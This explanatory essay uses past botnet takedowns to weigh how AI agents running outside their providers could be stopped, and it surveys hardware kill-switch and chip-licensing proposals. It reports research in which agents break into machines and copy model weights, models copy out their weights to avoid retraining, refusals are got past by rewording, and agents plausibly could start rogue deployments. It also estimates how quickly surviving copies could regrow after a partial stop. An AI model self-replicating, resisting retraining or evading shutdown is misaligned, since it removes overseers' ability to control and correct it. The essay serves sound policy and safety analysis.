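A central stop would miss AI agents that run their own copies of the weights on other people's machines. How much that matters depends on what the surviving agents, or the people behind them, do next. People who cite Conficker expect the software to persist, while those who cite Emotet expect a stop to last once defenders control the servers. Defenders acted against four other botnets between 2008 and 2023. The gangs behind all four were later active again in some form, but only TrickBot's continued much as before.

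### Machines that found new servers

Srizbi was the largest source of spam in 2008. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) estimated that 210,000 to 275,000 of its machines were active on a given day that April. They compared the infected addresses that sent spam to an American university with those that sent it to a company in Tokyo. If the botnet picked its targets at random, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of addresses seen at both sites gives the total number of active machines. For example, if the university saw 100,000 addresses, the company saw 150,000, and 60,000 appeared at both, the total would be 250,000.

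The Srizbi botnet's control servers were all at one hosting company, McColo. On 11 November 2008 the two internet providers that connected McColo cut it off, and the spam stopped. A week later the security company FireEye (2008) counted over 450,000 addresses still sending requests to the disconnected servers.

The machines also had a fallback based on domain generation. According to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009), they looked for four domain names that changed every 72 hours. FireEye worked out the names and registered them itself, but gave up as the costs mounted. On 25 November, a day after FireEye stopped, somebody else registered the names and Srizbi was sending spam again. If Krebs's figure covers every version of the malware, an industry group could have afforded the names needed, which came to about 490 a year, compared with 91,000 for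 Conficker.

Srizbi's comeback was weaker than it first looked. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reported that about 100,000 machines could reach the new servers, most of which were in Estonia, for about 13 hours before the Estonian servers went offline. The operators had time to do little more than load a template for Russian-language spam, probably as a test.

Mori and colleagues followed Srizbi for five more months. The older version never returned. A newer version reappeared about two weeks after the shutdown but spread less widely, and Microsoft may have held it back further by adding Srizbi to its free removal tool in February 2009. At the Tokyo company, Srizbi's share of all spam fell from 30–45% before the shutdown to 2–8% after it. Total spam there stayed at about half its peak for more than four months, but at a research network it had almost regained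 its old level by April 2009. The researchers suspect the spammers had moved to other botnets.

TrickBot recovered more fully. Microsoft (2020) said TrickBot had infected over a million devices since late 2016. In September 2020 the US military's Cyber Command planted corrupted settings on its control servers, according to IBM's *Trickbot rising* (2021). In October Microsoft obtained a court order and began disabling the servers. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that it disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified and 58 of the 59 that the gang then tried to add. By 18 October, that made 120 of 128, or 94%. The seven survivors from the first group were infected household devices such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners.

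Microsoft could find a new TrickBot server, settle the legal basis for acting and shut the server down in under three hours. It saw signs that the gang behind TrickBot was spending its time rebuilding and had asked a competing gang to deliver TrickBot. Microsoft's main aim was to keep the gang busy until the US election on 3 November, and it seems to have achieved this.

That October, the security company Intel 471 judged that TrickBot's operators would have little trouble rebuilding even if somebody cleaned every infected machine. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) describes new servers within days and new attacks within weeks. US authorities charged and detained two of the gang's programmers in 2021, but the leaders stayed free, and the security company Check Point saw TrickBot on more than 140,000 systems that year.

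Falling out of date did more to end TrickBot than losing 94% of its servers. The gang shut down the network itself on 24 February 2022. Security products had become good at detecting its ageing code, which made access to infected computers harder to sell. Conti, a ransomware gang, had also recruited several of TrickBot's senior members, who moved to a newer program.

### Gangs that started again

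GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins, was built to survive a takedown. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, the infected computers passed orders to one another, checked signatures on important commands and, if they lost contact, tried a weekly list of 1,000 domain names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* gives estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers and more than $100 million in losses.

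On 30 May 2014 police and private companies took over the Gameover Zeus network, under court orders that let them redirect the infected machines to substitute servers. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active machines now contacted only the substitute servers, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. That is a decline of roughly 6% a week over about six weeks, some seven times Conficker's median rate. People evidently clean their computers faster when the malware steals from bank accounts.

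The old network stayed in the defenders' hands, but a new version of the malware appeared on 10 July. Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* says it arrived in spam from Cutwail, a separate botnet that had also spread the original. The new version dropped the peer-to-peer design and went back to central servers, which made it quicker to build but easier to attack. Security Affairs reported that Arbor Networks, a security company, found 12,353 infected addresses, about 2.5% of the lowest estimate of the old network's size. Researchers disagree about whether the original gang was behind it. Prosecutors had charged the gang's alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he remained free in Russia.

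In August 2023, the FBI gained access to the infrastructure of Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, routed their traffic through its own servers and made them download a file that removed Qakbot. German police had removed Emotet in much the same way. The FBI and its partners seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests.

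In May 2025 prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow with leading the Qakbot group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, he and his partners carried on after the takedown but used other methods "instead of a botnet". They allegedly flooded a company's staff with junk email, then tricked employees into giving them access, and were still doing so in January 2025. No court has tested these allegations. The journalist Lyons wrote that the botnet itself was back three months after the takedown. Both accounts can be true if the revived botnet was too small for the gang to depend on.

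Prosecutors brought the charges alongside Operation Endgame, an ongoing effort that police in several countries began in 2024. It aims to prosecute members of criminal groups as well as dismantle their networks. The charges do not stop Gallyamov, who lives in Moscow, from working, but the FBI had by then seized over $24 million in cryptocurrency from him, which did not require arresting him.

### What the returns had in common

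| Botnet | What the stop left in place | Who helped it return | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi, 2008 | Infected machines with a working fallback | Nobody; the machines reconnected | A newer version on fewer machines |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | The code and the alleged leader | The Cutwail botnet | A simpler version, at first on about 12,000 addresses |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Infected machines, code and leaders | A competing gang | The same network, until 2022 |
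| Qakbot, 2023 | The alleged leader and his customers | Ransomware gangs that still paid for access | Attacks by other means, and perhaps a small botnet |

Botnets came back with the same infected machines only where those machines could still connect to their operators. Where defenders redirected the machines or removed the malware, as with GameOver Zeus and Qakbot, the operators had to start again. Emotet's operators also had to start again, with new victims that TrickBot supplied.

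A botnet can be rebuilt faster with help from another botnet. Six weeks after the GameOver Zeus takeover, a new version began spreading through the Cutwail botnet's usual spam. An AI agent dropped by its provider might get similar help from a hosting company that ignores complaints, or from users who want it to keep running.

The effect of surviving source code is harder to assess. GameOver Zeus derived from Zeus, an older program whose code leaked in May 2011, and the peer-to-peer version followed that September. The timing suggests that the leak helped, but the Justice Department also linked Bogachev to an earlier version of Zeus, so he may have had the code already. Leaked code also needs a programmer who can change it, whereas an AI model's weights can be used as they are.

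The evidence that arrests make a stop last is weaker than the usual advice implies. Dave Loftus of Arbor Networks expected the new GameOver Zeus to grow until police caught the gang, and Intel 471 thought TrickBot was unlikely to close without successful police action. But no operation in the table caught a leader, so we can't tell from these cases whether catching one makes a stop last. Detaining a few programmers was not enough in TrickBot's case. The four cases also can't show how often botnets return, because botnets that stay dead attract less attention than those that come back.

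### Whether AI agents would adapt without an author

In all these cases, people did the adapting. They rented the new servers, wrote the new domain formula and found the new carrier. Srizbi's developers had written its seemingly automatic fallback in advance, and Conficker became harder to block only when its developer released another version. If an AI agent could do this work itself, arresting its makers would do much less to stop it.

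*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether an AI system would try to copy itself from whether it could, and summarises several earlier tests of the second. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave an agent running on an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, direct access to another machine, and it set up a working copy there in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published the same year, split self-replication into 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining computing power and staying in operation. On 15 of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But RepliBench scored each skill separately, and Pan's agent did not have to break into the other machine.

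In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, combined the steps in one test. To succeed, their agent had to break into a second machine, copy a model and its own program onto it, and get the copied model to answer requests.

| Model running the agent | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
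| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because the weights of those models stay with Anthropic and OpenAI. The 81% therefore measures how often a hosted model can install a different model on someone else's machine. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

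A copy becomes much harder to eradicate if it can make further copies. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked a second machine, 9% of runs produced another working copy. The figure for a third machine was 6%. In most of these runs, the researchers' software launched each new step. When the agent had to launch the next step itself, 2 of 32 runs succeeded.

The run across four countries had no such help. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian machine and left it alone. The chain produced three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last was still working when the researchers ended the run. They report one such run, which shows that the chain is possible but not how often it would succeed.

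The targets were easy. The researchers built each with a single simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and they gave the agent the target's address. Each target also had hardware able to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle for a real agent, but they did not test this.

Within those limits, the agents adapted. They met a different flaw at each step and chose how to move the files and set up the copy, so defenders could not have relied on one pattern to spot them. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

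But nobody was trying to stop the agents either, so the experiment does not show whether they could rebuild while someone dismantled their work, as TrickBot's gang did in October 2020. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI comes closer. OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had exploited and resumed its tests, and a day later agents got back onto the internet. No human wrote the workaround, but OpenAI's staff had restarted the tests.

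The evidence is mixed on whether an AI system would try to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested attempted to do so when their work put them under pressure. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models told to try succeeded 60% of the time in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. The attempts seem to need a particular trigger, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate.

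A person can supply the motive instead. Some models in the experiment refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 62% of its first-step runs. But rewording the request often got past the refusals, and anyone with the weights can train them away. TrickBot's gang spent more than $20 million on its infrastructure in 2021, according to Hold Security, as quoted by The Record. A gang with that much money could restart an AI agent after each stop and let the agent handle the details.

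### An illustration: a stop that reaches 99%

Suppose a million copies of an AI agent are running on other people's machines, each with its own copy of the weights, and a stop reaches 99% of them. That leaves 10,000 running, so it matters a great deal whether they can multiply.

| What the 10,000 do | After 4 weeks | After 7 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay at Conficker's median rate | 9,600 | 9,400 | 6,300 |
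| Decay at GameOver Zeus's early rate | 7,800 | 6,500 | 400 |
| Double every week | 160,000 | 1,280,000 | As many as there are machines to run them |

If c is the share of copies stopped and d is the time the rest take to double, the old number returns after:

T = d × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

If a stop removes 99% of copies and the survivors double every week, the number of copies returns to its original level in 6.6 weeks. Stopping 99.9% would add only 3.3 weeks. Keeping the stop at 99% but slowing the survivors so that they double every two weeks would add 6.6.

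Weekly doubling is not a forecast, though malware has grown faster than that from a small start. SC Magazine's *Infection rate from Zeus variant grows 1,879 percent* reports that growth over three weeks for the new GameOver Zeus, which means it doubled about every five days. AI agents would double weekly if each copy made one more copy a week. At the 6% success rate seen at the third machine, that would take about 17 attempts, and a successful copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. The agents would have enough time, but they might run out of suitable machines, which would slow growth.

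If the copies double each week and defenders remove a share r of them each week, the number falls when 2 × (1 − r) is less than 1. Defenders who keep working therefore need to remove more than half of the copies each week, not 99%. Ordinary clean-up removed far less, about 6% of GameOver Zeus infections a week and under 1% of Conficker's. Detection may also be too slow, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to notice an intruder. A copy of an AI model might be easier to notice because it moves very large files and keeps a machine's processors busy, although companies that work with AI do both every day.

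Repeating the central stop would work better. Three stops a week apart, each reaching 99% of the remaining copies, would cut the million copies to about four, even if the number doubled between stops. This assumes that the survivors are as easy to reach as the rest were. The next stop would probably catch copies that were missed because their machines were off, but every stop would miss copies on machines where nobody has the power to stop them.

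The TrickBot takedown is modest evidence that a second attempt to stop software can be at least as effective as the first. Microsoft disabled 90% of the servers it first identified and 98% of their replacements. It did better the second time because it knew what to look for and had hosting companies ready to act. Microsoft had promised to keep going until election day, and the gang was attacking again within weeks of the takedown.

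## Whether AI's need for scarce hardware makes it easier to stop

Palisade Research's agents could copy themselves from country to country because the researchers had put a suitable computer at every hop. Most computers on the open internet could not have run the model, whereas the Conficker worm ran on any unpatched Windows machine. People who think governments could still stop an AI that escaped its provider emphasize this difference. If a large model runs only on costly chips, and those chips come from a few factories and mostly sit in large datacentres, governments could control the machines instead of hunting for copies of the model.

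### What a model needs and what a home computer has

A model works at a useful speed only if its weights fit in memory that the processor can read very fast. The space they take up is easy to work out:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) in two bytes. Rounding it to one byte or half a byte makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate.

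| Model | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B (122 billion) | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The first two are open-weight models from Palisade's tests. The third is about as large as the strongest open-weight models, whose files total around 1 TB (1,000 GB) according to *The Closing Window* (2026). That paper, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. All the figures in the table are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

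An ordinary home or office computer has 8 to 16 GB of main memory, part of which Windows and the owner's programs already use. A gaming PC adds a graphics card with perhaps 8 to 32 GB. Nvidia's H100, a datacentre chip that sold for tens of thousands of dollars, has 80 GB. The smallest model in the table, even with its parameters rounded as far as possible, would therefore overload a 16 GB office computer, and the owner would notice. A good gaming card could hold it comfortably. The trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would need 13 H100s.

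A botnet's operator might try to pool many small machines. A million infected computers that each contributed 8 GB of memory could hold 8,000 copies of a 1 TB model. But each copy would be spread over 125 computers, and the calculation would have to pass through all of them in turn to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If each handover across the internet took 50 milliseconds, a token would take more than six seconds and a 500-token answer about 52 minutes. Home computers also go offline without warning. If each had a 1% chance of dropping out in a given hour, all 125 would last the hour only about 28% of the time. Keeping spare machines and working on many answers at once would help, but an agent that needed hundreds of answers, one after another, to break into one server would still take weeks.

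The scarcity argument is therefore strong for the largest models but much weaker for small ones, which are improving. In Palisade's tests, the newer Qwen3.6-27B broke in and copied itself at least as often as Qwen3.5-122B, which needs more than four times the memory.

### Where an agent could get its chips

An AI agent that had escaped its provider could rent hardware instead of relying on home computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on earlier work by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and lists what such an agent would need: a way to earn money, more computing power, the skill to install and maintain copies of itself, and the ability to adapt to changes in the security around it. Unlike Conficker, an agent that rents its hardware needs money, and each payment gives a bank or a cloud company a chance to ask who the customer is.

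In August 2025 this looked well out of reach. METR estimated that an agent would need to handle tasks that take a person weeks, and GPT-5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If "weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, that task length had to grow by a factor of 35, or about five doublings. At the average rate since 2019, one doubling every seven months, this would have taken until about August 2028. Agents have improved faster. In May 2026 METR published a measurement of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a level that the seven-month rate would not have reached until spring 2027. METR considers its current tests unreliable beyond 16 hours, and an agent that can finish a long programming task may still fail to run a business or hide from the police.

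The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies make before renting out computing power. This is another obstacle for an agent acting alone, but a human accomplice could pass the check for it, and Palisade's agents never faced one because they broke into computers instead of renting them.

Some agents already have access to the hardware they need. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff monitored them. METR concluded in its *Frontier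 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

A rogue deployment running on the developer's own chips would not be hindered by a scarcity of chips elsewhere. The developer could also shut it down, if the developer could find it. METR's evidence is limited because any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR let the companies redact non-public information. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

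### How many chips a hidden copy needs

Barnett accepts much of the hardware argument. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large datacentres, and a handful of factories produce nearly all the advanced chips. He describes a plan in which governments would use this concentration to ban training very large models. They would move all but small groups of chips into monitored datacentres, track new chips from the factory, and let foreign inspectors check for cheating.

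Barnett's plan depends on the difference between training a model and running one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett thinks it "very likely" that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for his plan to monitor. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He does not claim that today's models meet this definition, and his plan would let people keep using them.

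The 13 H100s from the example above would draw about 9 kilowatts at full power, roughly as much as three electric kettles. Barnett suggests that satellite images and power grid studies could help inspectors find large hidden datacentres, but neither would reveal a cluster of that size. Tracking nearly all the chips would not help much either. If, to use invented figures, the world had 10 million advanced chips and governments lost track of only 1% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for more than 7,000 clusters of 13.

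A government that had deleted every copy of a model could not prove it to a rival, because developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips. Barnett cites a report by Michael Vermeer of RAND on extreme responses to a dangerous model that could copy itself and adapt to attempts at shutdown. These include disabling electronics on the ground with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some datacentres are shielded against such a pulse.

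Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and judges how reversible each is. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of these are the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can run without people. The other two concern cheaper training. He collects estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take ten after about six years at the slower rate, or 20 months at the faster one.

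Barnett's argument is about whether anyone could run a dangerous model in secret, and a few hidden copies may matter much less than a million. A cluster of 13 chips can do only a limited amount of work in a day, and participants in the debate about rogue agents pointed out that an operation that grew by adding clusters would be easier to detect. Scarce hardware would then limit the size of a rogue operation without ending it. That limit would not be enough if a few copies could design a weapon or speed up AI research, as he fears.

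He concludes that governments should act before such a model exists. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, so governments might find out only afterwards that they had passed the point of no return. Among other things, he wants new chips to work only after their location has been verified, and governments to steer small buyers towards renting chips in large datacentres instead of owning them.

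### Chips that stop without permission

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predates Barnett's paper and contains the best-known design for controlling AI through its hardware. It proposed a protected security module on every high-performance datacentre chip. The module would check that the chip was running up-to-date, approved software and, where the rules required it, had a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

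CNAS intended the licences mainly for enforcing export controls. If investigators found that a buyer had obtained chips illegally, the issuer could let the chips' licences lapse wherever they were. Many chips already have some of the features this needs. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and some companies sell hardware that needs a licence to run. But these features were not built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to add enough protection. The scheme would also need a register of who owns the chips, and inspections where tampering was a risk.

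James Petrie worked out how such a lock might operate. He would put thousands of small circuits on each chip, every one of which controls some minor but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the routine that each circuit would follow:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's allowance is zero and it blocks its operation.
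2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero the circuit blocks its operation again.

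Each licence answers a fresh random number, so an old one is useless. The chip holds only the public half of the key, so an attacker who took it apart would find no secret to steal. Attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Petrie thinks his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits on a chip without breaking the parts those circuits control. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

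### Stopping by order and stopping by default

Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Botnet takedowns and software updates face the same difficulty, because a program keeps running until an order to stop reaches it. A licensed chip instead has to receive permission to continue.

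| System | What it does if no message arrives | What escapes a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Keeps copying itself | Any machine the order does not reach, or that rejects its signature |
| CrowdStrike's sensor | Keeps using its last settings | Computers that are off or offline |
| Emotet, once a machine has the police file | Shuts down on a set date | Machines that never fetched the file |
| Agent that calls a hosted model | Can take no further steps | Agents that switch to another model |
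| Open-weight model on ordinary chips | Keeps running | Every copy its owner wants to keep |
| Any model on licensed chips | Stops when the allowance runs out | Chips without a lock, or with a broken one |

The police file for Emotet came closest to working like a licensed chip, because once a machine had the file, Emotet would stop running on it without further instructions. But police first had to get the file to each machine, whereas a lock built into a chip at the factory would already be there.

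If chips stop by default when their licences expire, a breakdown at the issuer can stop them too. If each licence lasts L hours and a chip renews it every R hours, the chip keeps running for between L − R and L hours after the issuer refuses to renew. A breakdown at the issuer does no harm if it lasts less than L − R hours, so the longest breakdown that users can withstand is also the shortest time in which a refusal can stop a chip. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that the issuer has time to restore communications or even deliver new licences on storage devices. With a 72-hour licence renewed every 12 hours, users would be safe from any failure of up to 60 hours, but a dangerous system would run for at least 60 hours after the decision to stop it. OpenAI's Control Room is at the other extreme, with a stop in 35 seconds and no tolerance for failure.

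Petrie's allowance is a number of operations, so a busy chip would use it up sooner than an idle one. The allowance also resets to zero at every restart, so after a large power cut, every licensed chip in the affected area would need a new licence before it could do anything, and the network might still be down.

### What a licence would not stop

A licence allows a chip to run without identifying what it is running. If an agent broke into a hospital's server and installed its weights, the hospital's chips would go on receiving licences because the hospital had done nothing wrong. To stop the agent, the issuer would have to know which chips it was using or refuse licences to everyone, which brings back the danger of a universal switch. CNAS proposes a partial remedy, in which a chip could prove certain facts about its work, such as how much computing a training run had used, without revealing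 the data. Recognising a forbidden model would be harder, particularly if its operator had altered it.

Petrie set out to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with a billion dollars. That threshold makes sense if the concern is training. But if a few chips can run a finished model, a thief might need to unlock only a dozen and could spend months on each.

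Consumer graphics cards are another gap, because small models already fit on them. CNAS would apply licences mainly to datacentre chips and thinks limited controls on consumer cards would be useful only if governments restricted the cards' export.

### The chip makers' objections

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejected built-in controls in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says that they create single points of failure and would damage trust in American technology. The company says that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars contain its processors. Like the opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act, it cites the Clipper Chip. It accepts optional software that the customer controls, but compares a hardware switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking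 brake.

Part of Nvidia's objection does not apply to the CNAS proposal. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but CNAS rejects secret monitoring and back doors and proposes licences that users would know about. Most of the devices Nvidia lists contain chips that the proposal would not cover. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may prefer a chip that the US government cannot switch off.

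The objection about single points of failure is harder to answer, and Petrie concedes much of it. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's key, the chips would stop permanently. An attacker who stole the key could issue themselves unlimited licences, making the lock useless. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures conflict to some extent, since each backup gives an attacker another copy to steal.

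The licensing system would also have to run without a break for as long as anyone wants to use the chips. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have a thousand circuits each, and every circuit renews its licence twice a day. The system would then issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second.

### Location checks before licences

Congress has so far taken up a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced chips are to catch smuggling to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch". But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would have the Commerce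 Department study whether chips need further mechanisms, including one that could slow them down or turn them off.

Even location checks met resistance. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

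Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November it announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 datacentre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

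Under the act, the government would learn that a chip had gone missing but would have no means of stopping it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate. That would be the first proposal in Congress close to the CNAS design. It would have the least effect on chips already sold. A firmware update, which changes the basic software inside a chip, might add a licence check to some of them, but Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip could defeat the check by attacking a single point.

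## Who may push a stop to other people's machines, and at what cost

A licence check on a chip, like any other way of stopping software, works only if somebody has the right to use it and is willing to do so. In the Emotet case, police held the servers and wanted to use them, but they also needed a legal basis for changing computers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

### Police code on private computers

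The German police's removal file ran on infected computers around the world, including in countries where German police have no authority. The BKA, in a statement quoted by SearchSecurity, described the operation as part of international criminal proceedings and said it aimed to secure evidence and help owners clean up their computers. Those aims explain the redirection of infected computers to police servers better than the later removal, which collected no evidence, and neither aim gives German police authority abroad. The Malwarebytes researchers who analysed the file called pushing code through a botnet a thorny legal topic, even when police mean well.

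Few owners would have objected to losing Emotet, but its removal could set a bad precedent. A government that accepts Germany's deletion of Emotet from computers in its country will find it harder to protest when a less friendly state deletes another program from its citizens' computers and calls that program malware.

For Emotet-infected machines in the United States, FBI agent Blair Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* (2021) asked a federal court in North Carolina for a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A US magistrate judge can normally approve searches only in their own district, but this rule lets one judge approve remote searches across the country if the FBI is investigating someone for damaging computers with hostile code and the damaged machines are in five or more districts. The warrant barred the FBI from altering how the computers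 worked except in the ways it listed.

The FBI relied on the same rule two months later, when it deleted hostile code from companies' email servers. In January and February 2021, hackers had used undisclosed flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which organisations run on their own servers to handle email. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let an outsider run commands on a server over the internet. Microsoft published the flaws and a patch on 2 March, and other hackers rushed to attack unpatched servers.

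Owners removed thousands of web shells that month, but hundreds remained at the end of it. An FBI agent told a court in Houston that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove theirs because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill. According to the agent's request, which the court released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), agents would connect to each web shell, enter its password, copy it as evidence and send a command through it that made the server delete the shell. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

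The court gave the FBI 14 days from 9 April to carry out the operation, which was over by 13 April. It also let the FBI wait up to 30 days to tell the owners, because a warning might have prompted the hackers to change the web shells first. The warrant covered only web shells on an attached list, and agents could not read other files or change how the servers worked. The Justice Department (2021) therefore warned owners that it had not patched the flaws or looked for other malware. Until an owner installed Microsoft's patch, hackers could use the same flaws to get back in.

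### Nine warrants for PlugX

PlugX is a program for spying on Windows computers. A version that spreads through USB sticks received commands from a single server at an IP address fixed in its code. The FBI attributes this version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group it believes the Chinese government pays. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia discovered the server in September 2023 and that French police had taken control of it by July 2024.

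PlugX already had a command that made it delete itself, so the police did not need to write a removal file. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the command made PlugX erase its files, remove the settings that started it with the computer, stop running and delete what was left. The FBI tested the command and found that it affected nothing else. When an infected machine connected, the server would request its internet address and send the FBI's delete command only if the machine was in the United States. Internet addresses show location only approximately, so this method could miss some American machines or reach a few abroad.

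Federal rules give officers at most 14 days to carry out a search warrant (Open Casebook, *Government Hacking*). Computers infected with the PlugX malware called in only when their owners switched them on, so the FBI kept going back to the court for new warrants. It obtained nine between 28 August 2024 and 3 January 2025, a span of 128 days, close to the 126 days that nine 14-day warrants can cover. The Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

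The FBI reached about 33 machines a day. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, so the FBI may have reached fewer than a tenth of the infected machines. The share could be much higher, because counting addresses can overstate the number of machines, as it did with Conficker. The owners learned of the operation afterwards, through their internet providers.

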